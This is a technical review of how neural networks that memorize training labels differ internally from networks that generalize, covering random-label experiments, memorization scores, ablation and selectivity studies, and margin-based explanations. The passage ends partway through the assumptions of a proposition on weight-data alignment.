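# Internal differences between neural networks that memorize and networks that generalize

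## What does it mean for a network to memorize?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent, runs labelled examples through the network in small batches and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. An image classifier, for instance, takes in pixels and returns a probability for each class. Its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. The difference between the two is the generalization gap. Loosely speaking, a network generalizes when what it learned works on new examples, and memorizes when it gets training examples right in a way that does not carry over to new ones.

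Researchers disagree considerably about what "memorization" means. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, list seven definitions and call some of the field's usage contradictory. They interpret one of the seven, "exact memorization" in language models, as simply accuracy.

### The random-label experiment

Much of the modern work starts from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on the original data and, with the same architecture and training settings, on a copy with the same images but every label chosen at random. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by storing the answers. The main datasets were CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in a thousand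 classes).

| Network and dataset | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

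Test accuracy on random labels is necessarily at chance, but the networks' high training accuracy was a surprise. Classical learning theory explains a small generalization gap by the simplicity of the functions a learner can choose from. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a learner restricted in this way should fail to fit random labels even in training, because its test error must be high and the gap between training and test error is small. The networks fitted the random labels anyway, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels.

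The usual restraints on a network's complexity made little difference. With dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels, though AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input values each. Storing the answers therefore takes relatively few weights, and ordinary networks have more than enough.

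We can't tell from a near-zero training loss what a network has learned. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained twenty networks from different random starting weights on the same CIFAR-10 labels. When the labels were true, the networks largely agreed on images outside the training set. When the labels were random, all twenty gave the same answers on the training images but disagreed on the test images, with growing confidence. The starting weights therefore largely determined the predictions away from the training images. The disagreement also shows that memorizing networks don't all give a new image the label of its nearest training image under a shared measure of distance.

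### Three working definitions

**Fitting random labels.** *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) defines memorization as the behaviour of networks trained on noise. This definition makes memorization a property of a whole network and leaves no doubt that it occurred. But the case is artificial, and it does not always isolate memorization. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis et al., 2022) reports that networks trained on random labels still learn useful features if the training images are changed by random crops and similar alterations, known as data augmentation.

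**Fitting mislabelled examples among clean ones.** An experimenter adds label noise by giving a stated fraction of the training examples wrong labels. The memorized fraction *M* is the share of these mislabelled examples for which the network outputs the wrong label it was trained on. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) point out in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* that a network guessing among ten classes already scores about 0.1. They correct for this chance level with (*M* − *M*<sub>chance</sub>) / (1 − *M*<sub>chance</sub>), so an *M* of 0.55 becomes 0.5.

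How the labels are corrupted also matters. Replacement labels drawn from all ten classes are correct a tenth of the time, so relabelling 40% of the data makes only about 36% of it wrong. Labels drawn only from the nine wrong classes are not random, because an image never receives its correct label, and a network can learn from that pattern. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a label of this kind, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below chance, because the network had learned which digit each image was *not*.

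**Leaving one example out.** The most precise definition comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, and it applies to a single example:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here *S* is the training set, (*x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) is one example in it, *S*<sup>∖*i*</sup> is the same set without that example, *A* is the training procedure and *h* is the network it produces. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose a photograph of a forest on fire is labeled "forest". If 98 of 100 networks trained with the photograph call it a forest, but only 13 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.98 − 0.13 = 0.85. For an ordinary picture of green trees, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.97, for a score of 0.02. Feldman suggests counting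 a label as memorized if its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

The average leave-one-out score over the training set equals the generalization gap in expectation. The small Inception network in the table has a gap of about 0.14 with true labels and about 0.90 with random labels, so nearly every example must have a high score in the random-label experiment.

Computing the score by brute force would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared, for each example, the networks trained on it with those that were not. On CIFAR-100, which is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, 18,099 of the 50,000 examples scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored 0.3 or more. These figures are probably a little higher than they would be for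 the full datasets, because a network trained on 70% of the images sees fewer similar ones. The networks still generalize well, so memorization in this sense is normal in a good classifier.

Some high-scoring examples are mislabelled. Others, like the burning forest, are correctly labelled but atypical, and only networks that trained on them predict them correctly. Feldman argues that networks memorize both because a class consists of many subpopulations, most of them rare. A learner cannot tell from a single example whether it represents a rare subpopulation that will appear again, a one-off, or a labelling error. Since rare subpopulations together make up a sizeable share of future data, the learner does best by memorizing all such examples, even though some are useless. In support of this, Feldman and Zhang found that removing the memorized examples from ImageNet lowered test accuracy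 by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when the same number of examples were removed at random.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, put regular, atypical and mislabelled examples on a single scale. Their consistency profile is the probability that a network predicts the label of an example it has *not* trained on, as a function of the training-set size *n*:

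$$C_n(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\Pr\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\big]$$

*D* is a random training set of size *n*, and *f*(*x*; *D*) is the prediction for *x* after training on *D*. The average of the profile over *n* is the consistency score, or C-score. Jiang and colleagues estimated it for CIFAR with subsets of 10% to 90% of the data and 2,000 networks per size. Ordinary examples score near 1 even with small subsets. Mislabelled, ambiguous and atypical images score lowest, and some stay below chance at 90% of the data because the regularities in the other images lead the networks to predict a wrong class. At a fixed *n*, the profile matches the second term of Feldman's formula. Networks fit nearly everything they train on, so the first term is close to 1 and the memorization score is typically one minus the consistency value.

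Both scores describe a training procedure and a dataset, so they can't be computed from the weights of a single trained network. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to measure memorization more directly. While training a vision transformer on correctly labelled ImageNet images, they also gave each image a random label and trained a single extra layer to predict it from the network's internal state, without letting this task alter the rest of the network. By the end, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, so the internal state identified a large part of the training set image by image. Penalizing this ability raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points but made a different network perform worse on CIFAR-100, so reducing memorization did not reliably improve generalization.

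### Patterns first, noise later

Networks that end up memorizing noise first learn patterns shared across examples. Arpit and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized and tracked accuracy on held-out images with correct labels. This accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then declined as they fitted the wrong labels.

In a second experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a hundred networks for one epoch, a single pass through the data, and counted how many networks misclassified each example. With real data, many examples were classified correctly nearly every time or incorrectly nearly every time. When random noise replaced the images, all examples were about equally hard, and the error counts were distributed as if each result were a coin flip. Real images with random labels fit this pattern less well, which suggests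 that the networks used some shared structure even with random labels.

Researchers have not settled how independently a network stores its answers. Arpit and colleagues found that noisy data took more epochs to fit as the dataset grew, as expected if examples compete for the network's capacity. Attri and Guth found that the number of times a network had to be trained on each example fell as the dataset grew, for random labels as well as true ones. Arpit and colleagues used fully connected networks, while Attri and Guth used convolutional ones. This difference may account for the conflict, but no experiment has yet established whether it does.

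### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A *unit*, or neuron, produces one number in the layer's output, and its *activation* is that number for a given input. In a convolutional layer, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, "unit" means the full map of responses from one filter, also called a channel.

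*Ablation* means fixing a unit's activation at a constant and measuring how much worse the network performs. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set the activation to zero because setting it to the unit's average value did more damage. They use the term *single directions* because a direction can be a fixed weighted combination of units as well as a single unit.

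The *covariance* of two units measures whether their activations rise and fall together over a set of inputs, and a covariance matrix lists this number for every pair. Its eigenvectors are the *principal components*, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much of the variation lies along each. If two units always have equal activations, the first component is the diagonal between them and there is no variation along the second. Experimenters can ablate these directions too, as in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018). Principal components can also be computed for weights, with each unit's incoming weights as one data point.

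### Two kinds of comparison

Claims about the internal signs of memorization rest on one of two comparisons, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One way to study memorization is to compare a memorizing network with a generalizing one, typically the same architecture trained on random labels and on true labels. Morcos and colleagues made this comparison and found that networks trained on randomized labels lose accuracy faster under ablation. Such a difference is a property of the whole network. It does not show where the network stores any particular answer, or whether it stores answers in particular places at all.

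The other comparison is between memorized examples, mislabelled or atypical, and ordinary ones in the same network. Maini and colleagues made this comparison in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) and concluded that memorization spreads over many layers but involves only a few neurons in them. Both groups of examples pass through the same weights, so differences in training length or weight size between networks cannot affect the comparison. However, an atypical image differs from a typical one before any training, so an internal difference may reflect the image rather than memorization. Mislabelled examples are less prone to this problem because the experimenter can pick them at random from ordinary images.

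Studies also define memorization differently, and *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) suggests this is one reason they disagree about which layers are involved.

### What a useful signature must do

An internal measurement is of interest only if it separates networks that memorize from networks that generalize at equal training loss, because when the losses differ, the loss already separates them. But random labels take longer to fit. Attri and Guth modelled the number of presentations per example needed for 95% training accuracy as *a* + *b*/*n*, where *n* is the size of the training set. The constant *b* was about 75,000 in every condition, but *a* was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. For the full 50,000 images, the model gives roughly 12 presentations for true labels and 36 for random ones. Two networks compared at the same loss have therefore trained for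 different lengths of time, and two compared at the same epoch have different losses. A measurement has to separate the networks in both comparisons, or at least throughout training.

The size of a network's weights alone is an unreliable measure of memorization. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) note in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that the weights therefore keep growing if training continues after training error reaches zero, so their norm (overall size) depends mostly on when training stops. They correct for this by scaling the norm by the margin, the lead of the correct class's score over the highest wrong one. By this measure, networks trained on random labels were more complex than networks trained on true labels, and the gap grew with the size of the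 training set. Without this scaling, the norm can even rise as test error falls. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST images for a linear model, test error halved while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

The equivalent precaution within a single network is to compare examples that the network fits equally well. The network fits mislabelled examples late in training, so it may fit them with smaller margins, and answers with smaller margins are easier to disrupt regardless of where in the network they are stored.

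Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, demonstrates a measurement that meets these demands and shows its limits. He trained small networks on MNIST with either true or shuffled labels and examined the eigenvalues of the weight matrices, which show how many directions training has changed strongly. In the first layer, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay outside the range expected of random weights when the labels were true, compared with 76% when they were shuffled. The separation held when he matched the networks by training loss. Across 21 levels of label noise, one statistic of the eigenvalues (how slowly the largest ones tail off) accounted for 98% of the variation in test accuracy, while the overall weight norm accounted for 4%. When he kept the labels clean and varied only the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, the same statistic accounted for 17%, slightly less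 than the norm. Test accuracy varied little among those networks, which made it harder to predict, but Loftus describes the statistic as a detector of bad labels, not a general predictor of generalization.

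## Do memorizing networks rely more on single directions?

Loftus's statistic is computed from the weights alone, while ablation tests the running network. Morcos and colleagues concluded from their ablation experiments that memorizing networks rely more on single directions than networks that generalize do. Later work supports their measurements more strongly than their conclusion.

### The ablation experiment

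Morcos and colleagues used a fully connected network with two hidden layers on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. They trained separate networks on datasets with different fractions of the training labels shuffled. Shuffling left the number of examples per class unchanged. All of the networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy.

They then set units to zero in random order and tracked how accuracy changed as the share of zeroed units grew. They drew from all the hidden units in the MNIST network and from the channels of the last three layers in the other two. They used ten random orders, since any one order might happen to begin with important units. They measured training accuracy throughout, because a network trained on random labels does no better than chance on test data.

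The result is a *cumulative ablation curve*, which plots accuracy against the share of units removed. Accuracy starts near 100% and falls to chance when every unit is gone. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and a larger area means that the network tolerates losing more units.

On all three datasets, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. However, a network with more shuffled labels sometimes kept its accuracy longer than one with fewer.

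Setting units to zero tests only directions that coincide with units. To test others, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all units at once, which pushes the activations in a random direction, and increased the noise step by step. They scaled each unit's noise to the variance of its activations on the training set. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on shuffled labels again failed at lower levels of noise than those trained on true labels. The effect is therefore not limited to directions that coincide with units.

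### Why memorization might make a network fragile

Morcos and colleagues expected this result because of an argument about minimum description length, which is roughly the length of the shortest message from which someone could reconstruct what a network computes. A list of unrelated answers takes a longer message to describe than a rule that covers many examples. A memorizing network should therefore use more of its capacity, so random damage is more likely to hit something in use. The argument assumes that the stored answers take up a sizeable share of the network's capacity, which may not be true of a very large network.

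Suppose two networks each have ten units and classify ten training examples correctly. In the *shared* network, every unit contributes evidence for every example, and any six units are enough to classify all ten correctly. In the *lookup* network, each example depends on its own unit. Removing three units leaves seven in the shared network, so its accuracy stays at 100%. Removing three from the lookup network makes it misclassify the three examples that depended on them, so its accuracy falls to 70%.

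The table shows the removal continued until no units are left, and adds a version of the shared network in which three units are enough. For simplicity, it shows chance accuracy as zero.

| Units removed | Shared network, six units needed | Shared network, three units needed | Lookup network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
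| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve | 45% | 75% | 50% |

The area can mislead because it partly measures redundancy, which is not the same as having learned a rule. The shared network that needs six units tolerates light damage better than the lookup network but then fails all at once, and its area is slightly smaller. Only the version with more spare units has a clearly larger area.

A lookup network can also have redundancy. Suppose it has twenty units, two for each example, and either one is enough to give the right answer. Removing six units at random, again 30%, removes both units for a given example with probability 6/20 × 5/19, or about 8%. Average accuracy is then about 92% instead of 70%, although the network still only stores the answers.

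Spreading a signal across units also reduces the relative effect of noise. When ten units contribute equally to a sum, the signal is ten times that of one unit, but independent noise grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

Computation in real networks isn't divided as neatly as it is in the lookup network. *Reason to Rote* (2025), for example, reports that language models encode memorized wrong answers across many neurons, and that this memorization builds on the same computations that produce correct answers.

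### Networks trained on correct labels

A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them. Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the effect appears without shuffled labels, by training 200 networks with the same architecture on unmodified CIFAR-10. The networks differed in their starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The five networks that generalized best lost accuracy more slowly under ablation than the five that generalized worst.

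Across all 200 networks, those with a larger area under the curve tended to have a smaller generalization error. Much of this pattern came from a jump between clusters of networks, which Morcos and colleagues thought might reflect limited variety in the solutions that training found, but they still saw a negative correlation within clusters.

The learning rate is a possible confound. Morcos and colleagues varied it to obtain networks that generalized to different degrees. But a learning rate could improve generalization and robustness to ablation separately, which would make the two correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing networks trained with the same learning rate would remove this problem, but those networks would probably differ less in test accuracy, which would make the test weaker.

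Morcos and colleagues also tracked the area under the curve while a network trained on MNIST. The area began to fall when the training and test losses started to diverge. They report a rank correlation of −0.728 between the area and the test loss. This number is for the MNIST network according to their text, but for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 according to the figure caption.

The highest correlation came from a search over hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The rank correlation between the area and test accuracy was 0.914.

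Morcos and colleagues then used the area to select a model, picking the setting with the largest area from each random subset of 48 settings. This setting was the best of the 48 in 13% of cases, among the best five in 83% and among the best ten in 98%. For a random pick, these figures would be about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was one percentage point below that of the best network. This is a strong result for a method that uses no test data, but they presented it as a proof of principle on simple datasets.

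### Dropout and batch normalization

Morcos and colleagues argued that dropout, which removes units during training, should erase the difference between the two kinds of network only up to the dropout rate used. A memorizing network can survive dropout by storing each answer in several copies, like the lookup network with twenty units, but training favours only as many copies as that rate requires.

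The experiment used fully connected networks trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Whether the labels were true or shuffled, the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates.

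Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and variance within a training batch, had a broader effect. Convolutional networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 were consistently more robust to ablation than those trained without it. Batch normalization often improves generalization, and Morcos and colleagues suggested that it might do so partly by reducing networks' reliance on single directions.

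### Are class-selective units important?

If generalizing networks spread their evidence over many units, units that respond to only one class may matter less than they appear to. Morcos and colleagues measured this with a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>−max</sub> is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

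Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In the MNIST network, its rank correlation with the increase in test loss after removing the unit was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective channels were no more important than others. Batch normalization lowered selectivity but raised the information that a channel's activation carried about the class. Morcos and colleagues took this as a sign that highly selective units might even be harmful.

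In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that removing a single unit from a network trained on true labels can greatly lower its accuracy on particular classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. In a network that classified photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 changes overall accuracy by just 0.06 points.

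For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the class it affected most. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on it by about 28 points, while removing five at random had almost no effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found similarly uneven effects across classes after removing 10% or 25% of the filters in layers of another image classifier, and accuracy on some classes even rose.

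A network that generalizes can therefore depend heavily on single units for particular classes, which is evidence against the idea that single units hardly matter in such networks. This doesn't contradict the ablation curves, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare memorizing networks with generalizing ones.

Zhou and colleagues also found that dependence on single units can change without a matching change in generalization. Batch normalization reduced the damage that removing one unit did to the class it affected most, but left test accuracy about the same. Dropout on the channels of the last convolutional layer reduced the damage even more, but lowered test accuracy by two points.

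Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out two limits of removing single units. If several units do the same job, removing one makes the job look unimportant. Removal also tests a network that was trained with the unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit. They avoided both problems by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized the units' average selectivity.

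In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%, but reducing it below about 0.10 hurt accuracy. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

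These experiments are better evidence than ablation that networks can generalize without highly selective units. They don't show that selectivity is a sign of memorization, because Leavitt and Morcos studied test accuracy and did not train networks on random labels.

### Removing the strongest directions

Random ablation removes directions regardless of their importance. In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk also removed the directions that carry most of the activity. This harmed generalizing networks more than memorizing ones, the reverse of the result with random ablation.

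They took batches of 50 images from a single class and arranged a layer's activations in a matrix *A* with one column per unit. They then approximated *A* with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF):

$$A\approx\tilde{A}_k=U_+V_+$$

*U*<sub>+</sub> has *k* columns and *V*<sub>+</sub> has *k* rows, and neither contains negative numbers. Each row of *V*<sub>+</sub> is a pattern of activity across the units, and the approximation builds each row of *A* by adding these *k* patterns in different amounts. Collins and colleagues also used principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative values.

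One test passes *Ã<sub>k</sub>* to the next layer in place of *A* to measure how well the network works with only the *k* strongest patterns. In deep layers, networks trained on randomized labels did worse and needed more patterns to recover their accuracy. The other test passes on the remainder, *A* − *Ã<sub>k</sub>*, to measure how well the network works without those patterns. Here the networks trained on true labels lost the most accuracy, both with NMF and with PCA.

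A figure caption in the same paper seems to contradict this. According to its heading, the removed directions are more important in networks "with induced-memorization". But the next sentence describes greater damage "compared to memorizing networks", which makes sense only if the heading is about networks that do not memorize. The heading is probably missing the word "no". The same omission would explain why the caption describes networks with induced memorization as the most robust to random ablation, when the main results show the opposite.

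The toy networks show how both orderings can be true. Suppose all ten examples belong to one class. In the shared network, every unit is active for every example, so the activation matrix is all ones. A single pattern, "all units on", describes the matrix completely, and removing that pattern leaves only zeros. In the lookup network, a different unit is active for each example, so there are ten equally strong patterns, and removing one makes the network fail on only one example. The shared network is robust to losing three random units but fails if its one important direction is removed.

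Generalizing networks can rely very heavily on a few directions, but each is spread over many units, so random damage rarely destroys it. Memorizing networks seem to use more directions, each of which matters to fewer examples. "Reliance on single directions" is therefore a poor name for what Morcos and colleagues found. The difference in the number of directions fits the argument from description length, which is about how much of the network is in use.

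Random removal also cannot show whether some units memorize while others compute a rule. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) instead ranks units by importance in networks trained on arithmetic and tests whether they divide into these two groups.

### Can ablation predict test accuracy?

There are good reasons to doubt that ablation would generally work well enough to replace a test set, despite the correlation of 0.914. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 possible predictors of the generalization gap. They warn that training networks on different fractions of random labels can produce misleading correlations, because such networks are unlike those that people normally train. They warn that varying only one or two hyperparameters can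 also mislead, because those hyperparameters may affect both the predictor and generalization.

Both warnings apply to the work of Morcos and colleagues. Their main comparison is between networks trained with different fractions of shuffled labels. They varied only one hyperparameter, the learning rate, in the set of 200 networks, and only two, the learning rate and batch size, in the set of 192.

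As a stricter test, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compute the rank correlation within groups of networks that differ in just one hyperparameter, then average the results. In their example, a hypothetical predictor that detects only a network's depth and otherwise guesses would reach a correlation of 0.36 across all their networks, but only 0.11 on the stricter test.

Collins and colleagues partly replicated the prediction result. They trained 96 networks on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, weight decay and optimizers. The area under the random-ablation curve had a correlation of −0.61 with generalization error. The correlation was stronger, at −0.82, when they replaced random ablation with NMF, which takes the structure of the activations into account. For PCA they print −.064, apparently a misprint for −0.64, since they rank PCA between the other two.

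Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) ran the closest large test, in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed individual weights instead of whole units, and measured the smallest fraction of weights a network could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%, using 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares removing weights at random with two other predictors: robustness to small random changes in the weights, and a combination of margins measured at several layers. The numbers are rank correlations with generalization, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

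| Networks compared | Random removal of weights | Random changes to weights | Margins at several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 324 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Only dropout rate differs | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Only depth differs | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Only width differs | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Only data augmentation differs | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Only weight decay differs | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
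| Average of the five single-factor rows | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Random removal predicted the generalization gap well across all the networks, but mostly because of dropout. Dropout may be a confound here, since it trains a network to work with parts missing and also tends to reduce the gap. When only the width, data augmentation or weight decay differed, random removal predicted almost nothing. Margins did better overall but were also weak in those three cases.

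Other kinds of damage may be more informative. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) studied 550 image classifiers with nearly perfect training accuracy. They blended training examples with other examples in increasing proportions, either at the input or after the first layer, and summarized the accuracy curves as scores. On most of the tasks, these scores predicted the generalization gap better than the best earlier method. Blending also worked better than adding random noise. This supports measuring accuracy as damage increases, as Morcos and colleagues did, but it doesn't support using random ablation in particular.

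Robustness to ablation also depends on factors that have little to do with generalization. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and removed random units. Wider networks were much more robust than narrow ones with one common way of choosing the starting weights, but width made much less difference with another that spreads those weights more widely. Test accuracy held up as the networks grew wider in both cases.

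Casper and colleagues also showed that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still respond differently to ablation. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of 1 can be replaced by two identical copies with outgoing weights of 5 and −4. Together the copies contribute the same amount as the original unit for every input, so the network's outputs don't change. But removing one copy leaves a weight of 5 or −4 instead of 1. Conversely, adding units with outgoing weights of zero makes a network more robust to losing a given share of its units. Ordinary training may never produce such extreme cases, but it is safest to compare ablation curves between networks with the same architecture and the same kind of starting weights.

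The recent experiment closest to a replication is in *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (Salah and Yevick, 2025). Grokking is delayed generalization, in which test accuracy rises well after a network has fitted its training data. Salah and Yevick trained a network with 256 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, using half of all possible sums. At various points in training, they disabled random units and measured test accuracy.

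After 1,000 training epochs, test accuracy had begun to rise, but disabling even a small share of the units disrupted it. After about 1,500 epochs, the network had generalized. Disabling up to 20% of the units then made little difference, and accuracy fell substantially only when about 50% were disabled. This pattern agrees with Morcos and colleagues, but the comparison is weaker because test accuracy before the network generalized was near zero with or without the disabled units. Measuring training accuracy in the same experiment would show whether the stored answers were fragile during the memorizing phase.

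### Do small margins explain the effect?

Networks trained on random labels might be fragile simply because they fit their examples with smaller margins, which makes their answers easier to disrupt. This is plausible because Neyshabur and colleagues found that random labels require larger weights relative to the margin.

The faster decline of memorizing networks under ablation could partly reflect a difference in loss. Morcos and colleagues compared networks with similar training accuracy, but networks with equal accuracy can have different losses. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks for a fixed 100 epochs. Random labels take longer to fit, so the networks trained on them had less time afterwards to enlarge their margins.

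Margins predict generalization in several studies. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) reports a very strong correlation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when margins are measured at several layers and corrected for scale. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) varied the size of the initial weights in 100 convolutional networks and found larger normalized margins in the networks with lower test error.

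Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.12, for the output margin. But they stopped training at nearly the same loss for every network, and output margins are closely related to the loss. Their result is therefore weak evidence about margins inside the network, or about networks that stop at different losses.

Margins do not seem to be the whole explanation. Kuhn and colleagues measured how much information margins share with robustness to pruning, after accounting for hyperparameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was only 0.012, compared with 0.045 for robustness to small random changes in the weights. They concluded that margins don't explain why robustness to pruning predicts generalization. This evidence is indirect because they pruned weights instead of units, and their networks were not trained on random labels.

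During training on MNIST, the area under the ablation curve began to fall when the training and test losses diverged. A falling training loss normally means the output margins on the training examples are growing, so if small output margins caused the fragility, the area should have kept rising. Margins inside the network could still have shrunk relative to the size of the activations, so this evidence counts mainly against the output-margin explanation.

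The two explanations are hard to separate inside the network. In the shared network, an example can lose four units before its answer changes, while in the lookup network it can lose none. That tolerance is a kind of margin, and it comes from how the network spreads its evidence. Multiplying all the lookup network's outgoing weights by 100 would make its output margins 100 times larger, but removing three units would still make it get three examples wrong.

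The comparison between networks of the same design still holds, with those trained on random labels losing training accuracy sooner under random ablation or noise. This is good evidence of a difference between whole networks, but not that memorizing networks depend on a few special directions. Among ordinary networks, random ablation is at best a modest predictor of generalization. It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from margins. To find out, researchers would need ablation curves for networks matched on training loss and on the margins in the layers from which units are removed.

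## What do a network's weights learn when the labels are random?

When a network is trained on random labels, its weights store the answers but also pick up statistics of the images, even though the labels carry no information about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved this for the first layer under simplifying assumptions, then observed it in image classifiers. They also observed it with true labels, so it is not a sign of memorization. Any such sign would have to come from other statistics of the weights.

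### Alignment between weights and data

Each unit in the first layer has one incoming weight for every input value, so its weights form a vector of the same length as the input. In a convolutional layer, the input is a small patch of the image. A 3×3 patch of a colour image has 27 values, so each filter has 27 weights. The data covariance Σ<sub>x</sub> describes how the input values vary together, and the weight covariance Σ<sub>w</sub> describes how the incoming weights vary together across units and repeated training runs. The two matrices are the same size, so their eigenvectors can be compared.

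Maennel and colleagues call the weight covariance Σ<sub>w</sub> *aligned* with the data covariance Σ<sub>x</sub> if each eigenspace of Σ<sub>x</sub> lies inside an eigenspace of Σ<sub>w</sub>. An eigenspace is the set of all eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue. If neither matrix has repeated eigenvalues, alignment means that the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, though their eigenvalues can differ.

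Their Proposition 1 makes three assumptions:

- The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.
- The initial weights come from an isotropic distribution, which is one that favours no direction.
- The labels are random and independent of the inputs.

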